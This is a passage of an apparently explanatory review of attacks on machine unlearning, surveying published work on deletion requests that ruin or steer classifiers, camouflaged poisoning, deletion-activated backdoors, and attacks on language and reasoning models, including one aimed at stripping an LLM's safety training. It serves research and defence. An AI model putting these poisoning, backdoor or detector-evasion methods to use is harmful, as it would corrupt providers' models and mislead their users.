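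The black-box results for CIFAR-10 are less certain because Huang and colleagues report them inconsistently. The text of their October 2024 preprint gives a maximum loss of 89.6 points on the retain set, but the results table gives a maximum of 42. The abstract gives a test accuracy of 8.5% after the attack, which fits the text but not the table. The abstract of the 2025 conference version repeats the 8.5%, which doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The table is the safer source because it breaks the results down by request size and includes averages and spreads. For ImageNet, the text understates the largest loss in the table. It gives 80.3 points, which is the table's maximum for ten images, but one request of 50 images caused a loss of 94.6.

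An attacker may not need a training image to start from. Huang and colleagues also ran the black-box search from images of random coloured pixels. Unlearning ten of the resulting images lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on the retain set by 67 points, and unlearning 100 lowered it by 21. Starting from photographs in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, did less damage: accuracy fell by 31 points with ten images and 9 points with 100. Huang and colleagues expect that a provider which compares requests with its training data would catch both kinds of image, since neither resembles anything in the training set.

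### Attacks that only query the deployed model

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, had already studied an attacker with much less access. In their scenario, a developer trains an image classifier and hands it to a server that sells access to its predictions. The server also handles unlearning requests but has no copy of the training data, so it can't retrain the model or check whether the data a user submits was in the training set. The attacker contributed up to half of the training images in one class and can query the model for its predicted probabilities, but never sees the result of unlearning before sending the request.

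Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it damages the model more than an honest request for the same records would have done. They first tried blending, in which the attacker mixes each of their images with one from another class. If $x$ is an airplane and $x_b$ is a cat, the submitted image is

$$x' = \lambda x + (1 - \lambda) x_b,$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The hope is that the server will forget something about cats when it unlearns the airplanes.

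Their main unlearning method was not plain gradient ascent. The server pairs each submitted image $z$ with an image of random noise $\hat{z}$, then changes the weights so as to raise the loss on $z$ and lower it on $\hat{z}$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \tau \Big( \sum \nabla_w \ell(w; \hat{z}) - \sum \nabla_w \ell(w; z) \Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the step size. The second sum is an ascent step on the submitted images, so part of the weakness that Huang and colleagues exploit is present here too.

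On CIFAR-10, unlearning 400 airplane images blended equally with cat images lowered accuracy on cats by 1.4 points more than an honest request did, and unlearning 2,000 lowered it by 8.1 points more. When the cat was fainter, the losses were 0.7 and 2.8 points. Fainter blends with birds, horses or ships lowered accuracy on those classes by at most 0.2 points, even with 2,000 images. Accuracy on the blended-in class did not fall on CIFAR-100 or on STL-10, a smaller set of higher-resolution photographs. Hu and colleagues call blending "not stable" in their conference slides and suggest that it changes the boundaries between classes too little.

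Blending was a poor way to make the model forget cats, but it looks more harmful in the paper's appendix, where it considerably reduced overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 73.2% after an attack with 400 blended images, compared with 79.3% after an honest request. With 2,000 images, it was 65.0%, compared with 78.7%. Cats make up only a tenth of the test images, so most of that loss must have come from other classes.

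The second method, which Hu and colleagues call pushing, moves each image towards the model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different labels. They reason that images near this boundary carry more information about where it lies, so unlearning them should shift it further. The attacker can find such images with existing techniques for fooling classifiers, which need only the model's predicted probabilities. Depending on the version, the image stops just short of the boundary or just crosses it.

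Pushing reduced accuracy most on the attacker's own class. The CIFAR-10 model recognised 87.8% of airplanes before unlearning and 81.7% after an honest request to unlearn 400 of them. It recognised about 29.5% after a hostile request for the same number, and about 2% after a hostile request for 2,000. Compared with honest requests, the hostile ones lowered overall accuracy by about 6 more points with 400 images and about 12 more with 2,000. Errors on airplanes account for nearly all of the 6-point difference. Hu and colleagues also found that an attacker can influence which wrong label the airplanes receive.

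The effect varied a lot between settings. On CIFAR-100, pushing lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points. On STL-10, accuracy fell by 17.4 points when 200 images were pushed across the boundary, but by 0.7 when the images stopped short of it. A ResNet lost at most 2.5 points where a VGG network, an older design, lost 5.7. The models were also weak to begin with, with test accuracy of 79.8% on CIFAR-10 and only 51.1% on CIFAR-100. When the server instead unlearned by training the model to give the submitted images random wrong labels, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about three points. Hu and colleagues think the random labels destroy the information that the attacker put into the images.

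Both papers call their query-based attacker "black-box", but the two attackers have very different requirements. Hu and colleagues' attacker uses only the probabilities that a rented model already returns, and needs hundreds or thousands of images to lower a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 6 to 12 points. The attacker in *Unlearn and Burn* does far more damage with only ten images, but has to observe the outcome of many trial unlearning runs.

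### Useful records that do harm when withdrawn

Any provider that keeps hashes of its training data can reject a deletion request for an image with altered pixels. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, therefore designed an attack in which every record submitted for deletion was in the training set. Before training, the attacker contributes specially made images with correct labels. Unlike ordinary poison, these images help the model learn. The attacker later asks the provider to delete them.

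To make them, the attacker uses dataset condensation, a technique for packing the information in a large dataset into a few synthetic examples. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be real images that the attacker has and $m_1, \dots, m_M$ the synthetic ones, with $M$ much smaller than $N$. A neural network $\varphi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ turns each image into a short list of features. The attacker chooses the synthetic images to minimise

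$$\operatorname*{avg}_{\theta} \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \varphi_\theta(x_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \varphi_\theta(m_j) \right\|^2.$$

This makes the average features of the synthetic images match those of the real ones across many networks. Because the calculation doesn't involve the provider's model, the attacker doesn't need access to it or knowledge of how the provider unlearns. Ma and colleagues checked that the condensed images were more informative by training networks only on them. These networks were more accurate than networks trained on the same number of ordinary images.

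The experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers and four approximate unlearning methods. For each method, Ma and colleagues first found settings that removed ordinary images without much loss of accuracy, then applied those settings to the attacker's images. On CIFAR-10 the attacker contributed 100 images, 0.2% of the training set. When the attacker had access to all the training data, unlearning the attacker's images with gradient ascent left test accuracy at 69.8%, compared with 89.4% after unlearning ordinary images. Two versions of the method that overwrites records with altered copies left test accuracy at 67.4% and 57.5%.

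Accuracy fell most with amnesiac unlearning, in which the provider records the weight changes it makes during training and later subtracts those that came from the forgotten data. CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped to 10.3%, about the level of guessing, compared with 86.0% after removing ordinary images. This method doesn't use gradient ascent, so the problem isn't limited to that update rule. Honest requests can also damage the model under this method, as removing ordinary images lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from about 64% to 47%.

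The attacker needs much less than the full training set. With 2% of CIFAR-10 to condense, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 11 points more than it did on ordinary images, and with 10% the difference was 18 points. Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who had none of the other contributors' data and condensed a different public dataset instead. Condensed images of plain handwritten digits, making up 0.33% of the training data, lowered accuracy on digits with photographic backgrounds from 98.5% to 74.9% under gradient ascent. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, images condensed from CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 6 points when they made up 1% of the data. An attacker without the other contributors' data can therefore do serious harm on an easy task, but did much less on a harder one.

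Screening at the training stage may not help either. Five automatic detectors for poisoned data flagged none of the condensed CIFAR-10 images, although they caught 57.5% to 100% of the images from three standard backdoor attacks. The detectors are designed to find outliers, and these images were made to lie near the middle of the data. Ma and colleagues did not test whether a person would notice anything odd about the images.

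This attack would fail if unlearning matched retraining, as its definition requires. When Ma and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 without any of the attacker's images, test accuracy was 89.7%, practically the same as with them. The other training images already contain everything the condensed ones summarise, so a provider that retrained would lose almost nothing. The damage comes entirely from the difference between the approximate update and retraining. For genuine records, Huang and colleagues' linear learner gives the same result as retraining, so withdrawing condensed images would do it no special harm, but altered records can still make it misclassify its whole retain set. Checking that every submitted record was in the training data would therefore protect that learner, but not the networks that Ma and colleagues attacked.

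### Other methods, other kinds of model

All the experiments described so far used image classifiers. Images suit this kind of attack because an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount but cannot make a word slightly different. Huang and colleagues call language models an open question and limit their claims to methods based on gradient ascent. They did not test negative preference optimisation. Its first step is identical to gradient ascent's, so a provider that made only one update with it would be just as exposed. It is harder to predict whether its slower later steps would limit the damage in a longer run.

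Later attacks have targeted properties of the model other than accuracy. *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2024) studies unlearning requests that make a model easier to fool with altered inputs. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) presented another attack through malicious requests, in *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Refusal Is Not an Option*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to large language models, aiming to make them unlearn their safety training.

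## Can an attacker choose which answers go wrong?

An attacker who ruins a whole model will soon be noticed, and the provider can restore the old weights. Several published attacks are instead designed to make the model wrong about a few chosen inputs without changing most of its other answers. Huang and colleagues' attack on a single CIFAR-10 class was a coarse version of this. The attacks below target individual inputs, for example to make the model label one photograph of a bird as a dog.

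Let $x_t$ be the target input and $y'$ the wrong answer that the attacker wants. With $U(w, F)$ for the weights after the provider has unlearned the forget set $F$, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{F} \; \ell\big(U(w, F); x_t, y'\big).$$

The attack succeeds if the unlearned model has a low loss on the wrong answer $y'$, which means it gives that answer a high probability. The formula has no term that preserves the model's other answers. Attackers mostly rely on small requests and slight changes to each record. They can search for $F$ by altering records or by choosing which genuine records to delete.

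### Altering the records

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, study an attacker who claims that some of their training images contain noise and asks the provider to unlearn it by replacing each image with a cleaned version. One of the unlearning methods they attack does this in a single step, with the same update as the server in Hu and colleagues' experiments. That server used random noise as the replacement, but here the attacker supplies the replacement, so they control both the original images and the new ones. In most of the experiments, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

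In the main tests, the attacker had white-box access to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and wanted it to label certain birds as dogs. With 6% of the training images altered, the attack succeeded about 76% of the time against the update above and 87% of the time against amnesiac unlearning. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the first method, but it worked in 36.5% of attempts against amnesiac unlearning when added to 10% of the images. On 50 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, the attack succeeded 62.5% of the time with 8% of the images altered and changes up to twice as large.

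If the model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a 6% request would cover 3,000 of them, whereas Huang and colleagues ruined a similar classifier with ten. Causing errors on one target without affecting other answers seems to require far more data than ruining the whole classifier.

Exact unlearning gave no protection. Qian and colleagues trained a SISA system with five shards on 40% of CIFAR-10 and attacked three of the shards, just enough for a majority vote. The attack succeeded 75% of the time with 6% of the images altered and 97.5% with 10%. Retraining should be immune to records outside the training set, but in this scenario the provider adds the attacker's altered images to that set as replacements. This is ordinary data poisoning submitted as a correction, and a provider that only deletes records, without accepting replacements, would not be exposed to it.

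The most reliable attacks also lowered the model's test accuracy. On Dogfish, a small dataset of dog and fish images, accuracy was above 88% after the attacker altered 4% or 6% of the training data. With 8% or 10% altered, the attack almost always worked, but accuracy was only 75% to 79%. A provider that tests its model after unlearning would probably notice accuracy that low.

### Choosing which genuine records to delete

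Genuine records pass any authenticity check, but the attacker must choose which ones to delete. There are about $10^{85}$ ways to pick 50 records out of 1,000, too many to try them all.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues tackle this search in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (2023), first for an attacker who sends all the requests at once. They replace the yes-or-no choice for each record with a continuous weight, then use second derivatives to find good weights, according to *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). This takes a lot of computation for a large language model, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues use gradient matching, a shortcut from research on data poisoning.

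Gradient matching avoids running the unlearning procedure during the search. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on record $i$, and let $d = -\nabla_w \ell(w; x_t, y')$ be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the wrong answer more likely. Gradient ascent on the forget set moves the weights along $\sum_{i \in F} g_i$. The attacker therefore wants this sum to point the same way as $d$, and measures the agreement by

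$$\frac{d \cdot \sum_{i \in F} g_i}{\|d\| \, \big\|\sum_{i \in F} g_i\big\|},$$

which is 1 when the two directions are identical, 0 when they are at right angles and $-1$ when they are opposite.

Take an invented model with two weights, where $d = (3, 4)$. The attacker owns five records:

| Record | Gradient | Dot product with $d$ | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 |
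| B | (1, 2) | 3 + 8 = 11 | 0.98 |
| C | (2, 1) | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0.89 |
| D | (−2, 1) | −6 + 4 = −2 | −0.18 |
| E | (6, 0) | 18 + 0 = 18 | 0.60 |

Forgetting A has no effect on the target to a first approximation, and forgetting D makes the wrong answer slightly less likely. B and C together give $(3, 3)$, which has a dot product of 21 with $d$ and an agreement of 0.99, better than either alone. With a step size of 0.01, forgetting both raises the log-probability of the wrong answer by about $0.01 \times 21 = 0.21$, so its probability grows by roughly 23%.

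Record E has the largest dot product of any single record, but much of its push is in a direction unrelated to the target. Chen, Zhao and colleagues drop the denominator to save computation, so the score of a forget set is the sum of its records' dot products. The attacker can then rank the records one by one and take the top of the list. However, this ranking favours records like E, which probably do more damage elsewhere.

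The approximation is accurate only while the weights stay close to their starting values. A long unlearning run, or one with a large step size, can move them so far that the original gradients no longer predict the result.

In a later comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested Zhao and colleagues' attack using a VGG-16 classifier on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the training data unlearned, the attack succeeded in 80% to 90% of cases across five unlearning methods, including SISA, and test accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. The SISA result fits Huang and colleagues' finding that exact unlearning is also sensitive to the choice of genuine records.

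### Why the order of requests matters

Zhao and colleagues also consider requests that arrive one after another. Each update changes the weights used to compute the next gradient, so making the same deletions in a different order can produce a different model.

A hypothetical classifier with a single weight, $w = 2$, shows how large the effect can be. It scores a record by multiplying the record's value by the weight, and labels the record positive if the score is positive. With the logarithmic loss, an ascent step on a positively labelled record lowers the weight by the product of the step size, the record's value, and the probability the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. The step size is 10, and the attacker owns record P, with value 1, and record Q, with value 3.

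If the provider unlearns P first, the wrong label has probability 0.119 and the weight falls to 0.81. This also makes the classifier less confident about Q, so unlearning Q lowers the weight by another 2.44, to $-1.63$. If the provider unlearns Q first, the weight falls only to 1.93 because the classifier is still very confident about Q, and unlearning P then lowers it to 0.65. Of these two orders, only unlearning P first makes the classifier give a wrong answer for a target with value 1 and a positive label. The attack would also have failed if the provider had unlearned both records in one step, because the weight would have ended at 0.73.

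Zhao and colleagues treat the sequential attack as a problem in stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions when each one affects the next and chance plays a part. In a real service, other people's requests would be one source of chance, since the attacker can't know what the provider will unlearn between the attacker's own requests. If the provider retrained from scratch after every request, the order of requests wouldn't matter, because the final retain set would be the same whatever the order.

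### Leaving the choice of target until later

An attacker who plants records before training normally has to know the target by then, but Zhou and colleagues' attack lets the attacker choose it after training. The attacker first plants several groups of records, each of which pushes the weights in a known direction when the provider unlearns it. Once the attacker has chosen a target, they work out which way the weights have to move and request the deletion of a mix of groups that pushes them that way.

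In two dimensions, three groups are enough if their directions are 120 degrees apart, because combining two neighbouring pushes can give any direction in the plane. Three dimensions need four groups, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. The general shape is called a regular simplex. A neural network has millions of weights, so a practical number of groups can steer it in only a small fraction of the possible directions. Zhou and colleagues also place the groups where the loss is close to bowl-shaped, which makes the effect of deleting them easier to predict.

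This attack needs both planted data and white-box access to the trained weights. With an attack budget of 5% of CIFAR-100's training set, it succeeded in 88% to 92% of cases across the five unlearning methods, and test accuracy dropped by four to six points. The models' test accuracy was below 50% even before the attack, so their predictions on the targets may have been easier to change than a good classifier's. The best rival method in each test was only one to three points behind.

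The flexible attack's advantage appeared when the target was uncertain. Zhou and colleagues made the rival attackers spread their planted data over 5, 10 or 20 possible target classes. The rivals' success rates dropped sharply, to 5.9% for the worst of them, while the flexible attack reached up to 88.3%. Attackers who know their target in advance have little reason to prefer the more complicated method. Planted data can also hide a backdoor until a deletion activates it, which Liu, Wang and colleagues study in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*.

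### Attacking a shared model from one client

In federated learning, the attacker can be one of the participants. In *FedMUA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) imagine several banks that jointly train a credit-rating model. One bank submits unlearning requests for its own records to make the model give a competitor's customer a low rating.

The attacking client first looks for the records in its own data that most help the model to classify the target correctly. It scores each record $z$ with an influence function,

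$$-\nabla_w \ell(w; z_t)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla_w \ell(w; z),$$

where $z_t$ is the target with its correct answer and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Apart from $H^{-1}$, which corrects for how the loss curves, this is the dot product from gradient matching again. The client then alters the features of the most influential records so that they resemble the target's, unlearns the alterations on its copy of the model, and sends the changed weights to the server.

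The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradients used in the influence scores, although Chen, Lin and colleagues call this a black-box attack. The attacker has the weights because in federated learning the server sends the model to every client. The attacker also needs the target's features, which one bank may not hold for another bank's customer.

Most tests had two malicious clients out of 10 or 20, and 0.3% malicious requests. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the target any wrong label, which is easier than forcing a particular one. With similar data at every client, the average success rate was 91% on shopping records, 84% on handwritten digits and 92.5% on CIFAR-10, while overall accuracy fell by less than one point on average. Ordinary unlearning caused errors on at most 7.5% of the targets, averaged by dataset. Three methods of combining updates that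 are meant to resist malicious clients made little difference. When the clients' data differed, as it would between real hospitals or banks, the success rates fell to 70%, 49% and 84%, respectively.

The attack succeeded only 55% of the time on real credit records, the case that motivates it, against a model that was right about 56% of the time before the attack. Chen, Lin and colleagues suggest that tables of numbers and categories are harder to manipulate than images. The attack also weakens as more clients take part, because the server averages over all of them. Success dropped considerably when the two attackers were among 60 clients, and a lone attacker among 20 succeeded about 10% of the time on handwritten digits. A single attacker would presumably have much less effect on a service with thousands of phones.

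Attacks that work on one central model don't necessarily work in a federated system. When Chen, Lin and colleagues adapted Zhao and colleagues' selection attack to a federated system, it almost never worked on handwritten digits and succeeded about 20% of the time on CIFAR-10.

### Wrong answers with a convincing rationale

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes out its intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The trace makes a targeted attack harder to hide, because if the attack changes only the answer, a user may see that the trace supports a different one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues therefore try to change both the trace and the answer.

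The attacker wants the unlearned model to give a high probability to a whole false sequence, the misleading trace followed by the wrong answer. A trace can run to hundreds of words, and most of them have little bearing on the conclusion, so they dilute the push towards the wrong answer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues add a term to the objective that concentrates on a few words that tend to determine the trace's conclusion, such as words of praise or criticism when the model judges whether a film review is favourable.

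An attempt counts as a success only if the final answer is wrong and the trace supports it. A simple rule compares the answer with the correct one. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, scores how well the trace fits the answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score has to exceed a threshold. This is a modest standard, since a trace can support the wrong answer without persuading anyone who has read the review. Each test used 20 targets that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so each target accounts for five percentage points of the success rate.

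Chen, Zhao and colleagues attacked two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that they had fine-tuned on short film-review excerpts. The provider unlearned 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data by gradient ascent. Deleting selected genuine records worked better than deleting random ones at every size, and deleting records altered by attaching extra text worked better still. With 5% of the data, the altered records produced three times as many successes as the same records with random additions. Because that baseline was weak, the increase doesn't mean that most attempts worked.

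They also tried the reverse, keeping the answer right while degrading the trace. They measured overlap as how much of a reference text the model still reproduced, in order, after the attack. With one unlearning method, the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 40% of their overlap when the request covered 2% of the data and 70% when it covered 10%, while the answers lost no overlap. This measure reflects wording more than logic, so a model that made the same argument in other words would also lose overlap.

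The attack also works on unlearning methods other than gradient ascent. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested it on Mistral-7B, using the TOFU benchmark's fictional authors and a provider that unlearned with RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representation of the forget set. After the attack, answers on the chosen targets lost almost all their overlap with the reference texts. Deleting random records reduced that overlap by about 38%. This attack differs from requests that damage knowledge of a whole subject nobody asked to remove, because the attacker chose the targets in advance.

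### Attacks without the weights

All the results so far in this section, including the federated ones, depend on the attacker having the model's weights. Attackers without the weights have to craft the request on a substitute model.

Qian and colleagues tested this with three image networks on CIFAR-10, altering 8% of the training images. When substitute and target had different designs, success ranged from 43% to 93%. Requests crafted on a VGG-16 transferred best, and those from MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, transferred worst. Qian and colleagues think this may be because they had trained MobileNetV2 less well. The attacker didn't need to know the target's design, but both models had learned from the same dataset, as in Huang and colleagues' substitute-model tests.

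Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested harder conditions, in which the substitute had trained on Twitter posts and the target on film reviews, and the attacker submitted the Twitter data for unlearning. They report transfer scores of 0.85 from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, and 0.94 in the other direction. They divided every success rate by the highest one in the comparison, so 0.94 means 94% of the best rate. The scores show that the attack loses little when it moves between these models, but not how often it works. The Twitter posts were also never in the target's training set, so a provider that can check for that would reject them.

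### The proposed defences and their cost

Qian and colleagues propose a repair that the provider runs after carrying out the requests. For a targeted attack to work, the altered records must have gradients similar to those of the mislabelled target, which makes them unlike other records of their own class. The provider groups each class's records by their gradients, looks for outliers, and unlearns those too. The table gives the results on Dogfish for the update that replaces images in one step.

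| Training data altered | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defended | Test accuracy, no defence | Test accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 65.0% | 0% | 88.6% | 82.7% |
| 6% | 77.5% | 0% | 88.3% | 82.4% |
| 8% | 97.5% | 0% | 77.2% | 81.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 79.1% | 80.5% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that the defence preserves accuracy and sometimes improves it slightly. That holds for the two larger attacks, but against the smaller ones accuracy fell by about six points, which is a lot to lose to protect a few targets. With SISA on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the attack's success rate to 5% or less and accuracy rose by about 10 points, a gain they do not explain. All these models were under attack, so the results do not show how the defence would affect accuracy for a provider whose requests were all honest. Such a provider would be unlearning unusual but legitimate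 records for no benefit.

The defence against FedMUA takes less computation but is weaker. Chen, Lin and colleagues noticed that malicious clients sent larger updates than others in the early rounds, so their server scales down unusually large updates. In the strictest version, which cuts these updates to a tenth of their size, the attack still succeeded 35% of the time on shopping records, 15% on handwritten digits and 58% on CIFAR-10. The defence adds little computation, but Chen, Lin and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the defended model. A hospital with unusual patients might also send large updates, and this rule would shrink its contribution. Two existing defences did worse. Adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately misleading inputs, left average success at 65%, and an anomaly detector lowered it by only 20% on average.

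Zhou and colleagues offer no defence, but they ran three backdoor detectors on models attacked with their method, and none flagged an attack. The detectors may have missed it because they were built to find backdoors, whereas this attack steers the weights directly and needs no trigger in the input.

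## How can a deletion activate an attack planted earlier?

An attacker can plant an attack before training and use the unlearning request only to activate it. In the camouflage attack outlined earlier, the attacker contributes both poison and camouflage records that cancel the poison's effect. The model looks normal until the provider deletes the camouflage at the attacker's request.

### A vote among training records

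Suppose a classifier labels a new photograph by finding the most similar pictures in its training set and taking their most common label. The photograph shows a cat, and the five clean records near it are all labeled "cat". The attacker adds eight poison records labeled "dog" and six camouflage records labeled "cat".

| Training data near the photograph | Votes for "cat" | Votes for "dog" | Answer |
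|---|---|---|---|
| Clean records only | 5 | 0 | Cat |
| Poison and camouflage added | 5 + 6 = 11 | 8 | Cat |
| Camouflage deleted | 5 | 8 | Dog |

With $c$ clean, $p$ poison and $m$ camouflage records nearby, the attack needs $c + m > p$, so that the poison is outnumbered at first, and $p > c$, so that it has the majority once the camouflage is gone. In this example, eight poison records need at least four camouflage records to hide them. The attacker can delete the camouflage one record at a time. The third deletion produces an 8–8 tie, and the fourth changes the answer to "dog". *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) describes a similarly gradual attack, in which a series of requests exposes a backdoor.

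A neural network doesn't count neighbours, but training adds up the gradients of many records, and records that pull in opposite directions can cancel. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Poison*, describe a case where they cancel exactly. Take a two-class problem with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a model that gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$, and the loss $-y f(x)$. For every poison record, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label. Together the two contribute

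$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

to the total loss, whatever the weights are, so training proceeds as if neither record existed. Deleting the copy leaves the poison at full strength. A provider could easily spot this camouflage by looking for images that appear with both labels, and the trick works only for this kind of loss. In their main experiments, Di and colleagues therefore use separate, correctly labelled images.

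### Why correct unlearning completes the attack

In the voting example, the attacker did contribute the six camouflage records, and they were in the training set. Each may be a correctly labelled picture of a cat. If the provider deletes them and retrains from scratch, the new model is trained on five clean records and eight poison ones, and it outputs "dog". This is the result that the definition of unlearning requires. A method with a certified bound on its distance from retraining would guarantee that the attack had nearly reached full strength.

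Exact unlearning defeats attacks that rely on invented records, but it completes this one. The provider's mistake was accepting the poison earlier. Deleting everything the requester ever contributed would undo that mistake and bring the vote back to 5–0, but an attacker can avoid this by contributing the poison and the camouflage under different names.

In SISA, a form of partitioned retraining, camouflage can only hide poison that lands in the same shard. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning* still reports that its attack succeeded both under SISA and under exact unlearning in general, probably because random assignment gives every shard roughly the same mix of poison and camouflage when the attacker has planted enough records.

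The attacker can also choose when the attack takes effect, whereas ordinary poison takes effect as soon as the provider deploys the model. Di and colleagues imagine a social media platform that uses a classifier to filter out indecent images. An attacker wants one such image of a politician to pass as safe, but not until shortly before an election, so they wait until then to file the deletion request.

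### *Hidden Poison* in experiments

Di and colleagues wanted the model to give one chosen test image a chosen wrong label. Their poison images come from the class with that wrong label, and their camouflage images usually come from the target's true class. All the images keep their correct labels, and the attacker changes each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker finds these changes with gradient matching, the shortcut described earlier for choosing which records to delete. The attacker first alters the poison so that training on it moves the weights towards the wrong answer for the target, then trains a model on the poisoned data and alters the camouflage so that it moves that model back towards the right answer. The attacker needs to know the design of the provider's model and to compute gradients on a trained version of it, for example by training one on the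 same data.

On CIFAR-10, the poison and the camouflage each made up 0.6% of the training set, or 300 images, and the provider unlearned by retraining from scratch. Di and colleagues report separate success rates for the poison and the camouflage, and they calculate the camouflage rate only from runs in which the poison worked. The table converts their percentages into numbers of runs, out of five for each network, and also shows the number in which both parts worked.

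| Network | Poison worked | Camouflage hid it | Both worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Five runs per network are too few to rank the networks, but they show that the attack can work under exact unlearning with about 1% of the data. For the first four networks, accuracy on other images changed by less than one percentage point. When the camouflage fails, the attacker can't control when the misclassification begins, but the model still misclassifies the target image. A provider is unlikely to notice one misclassified image.

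More poison is harder to hide, as the voting example suggests. On a ResNet-18, 1% camouflage hid 1% poison in 80% of the runs where the poison worked, but it hid 2% poison in only 20% of such runs.

The attack did worse on larger pictures. Imagenette and Imagewoof are ten-class subsets of ImageNet with about 9,000 training images each. The attacker altered about 13% of these images, yet both parts of the attack worked in only about 20% to 38% of runs, and the models' accuracy changed by up to seven points. A simple linear classifier that separated animals from machines was easier to attack, with 0.2% poison and 0.4% camouflage succeeding in seven runs out of ten.

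Di and colleagues argue that a low success rate is not a serious obstacle, because an attacker can test attempts on their own model and submit only one that worked. If each attempt works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten works is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The strategy assumes that success on the attacker's model predicts success on the provider's. Some of their test attacks did succeed across different network designs, but they ran only three tests for each pair of designs. A later attack, *ReVeil* (2025), needs less access because the attacker makes both the poison and the camouflage offline, without using the provider's model.

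### Backdoors that deletion strengthens or inserts

A backdoor is more useful to an attacker than one wrong answer because it works on any input that contains the trigger. Liu and colleagues' *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* tests two ways to install a backdoor with a deletion request, only one of which requires the attacker to plant anything beforehand.

In the planted version, the attacker adds a faint trigger to some correctly labelled images of the target class, amounting to between 0.5% and 1% of CIFAR-10's training set. The attacker uses no camouflage, relying on the poison being too weak to attract attention, and later deletes some of their training images, chosen to make the trigger stronger. With 1% poison, the backdoor was already partly active before any deletion, and the trigger worked on 37% of inputs. After the deletions it worked on 58% if the attacker had supplied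 a tenth of the training data, and on 86% if they had supplied half. After the same number of random deletions, it worked on 24% to 31%.

In the 86% case, the provider deleted 3.9% of the training set, which also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 90.8% to 79.4%.

The other version needs only the deletion request. The attacker studies the finished model and searches jointly for a set of their own genuine images to delete and a trigger that will work once those images are gone. When an attacker who had supplied a tenth of CIFAR-10 had about 1,050 images deleted, the trigger worked on 72% of inputs and accuracy fell by four points. When the attacker had supplied half the training data, the success rate was 92% and accuracy fell by twelve points. For the same share of data, this version outperformed the planted one, probably because the attacker could fit the trigger to the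 finished model instead of choosing it before training.

It is less clear how much the deletion contributed. Liu and colleagues compare their attack with random deletions combined with a random trigger, which worked about 2% of the time. But an optimised pattern can fool many image classifiers that have no backdoor, so part of the 72% may come from the trigger alone. Testing the same trigger on the original model would have separated the two effects.

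Liu and colleagues tested the request-only version against three approximate unlearning methods. They tested only the planted version against SISA, an exact method, with 3% poison and an attacker who knew which shards held their data. The planted version again beat random deletion, but there is no comparable evidence that the request-only backdoor works under exact unlearning.

When the attacker couldn't see the model's weights and had to work on a substitute model, success rates ranged from 22% to 65% for the request-only version and from 49% to 77% for the planted version. Those attackers held 40% of the training data, a share that only a large image supplier is likely to have.

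### A forget set with nothing wrong in it

Camouflage records are altered images, so a provider that inspects a deletion request might notice them. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) describe an attacker who asks the provider to delete only unaltered images, which they call clean unlearning. They take the idea from Liu and colleagues but hide the trigger differently. Before training, the attacker adds the trigger to correctly labelled images from both inside and outside the target class. Because the trigger appears with more than one label, the model doesn't connect it strongly with any of them. The attacker then asks the provider to forget clean images from outside the target class. The update weakens what the model learned about those images and their label, and the trigger's connection to the target class becomes the strongest.

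The attacker poisoned about 5% of the training data. The table shows how often, in percent, the trigger worked before and after unlearning on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) and two sets of small photographs.

| Unlearning method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
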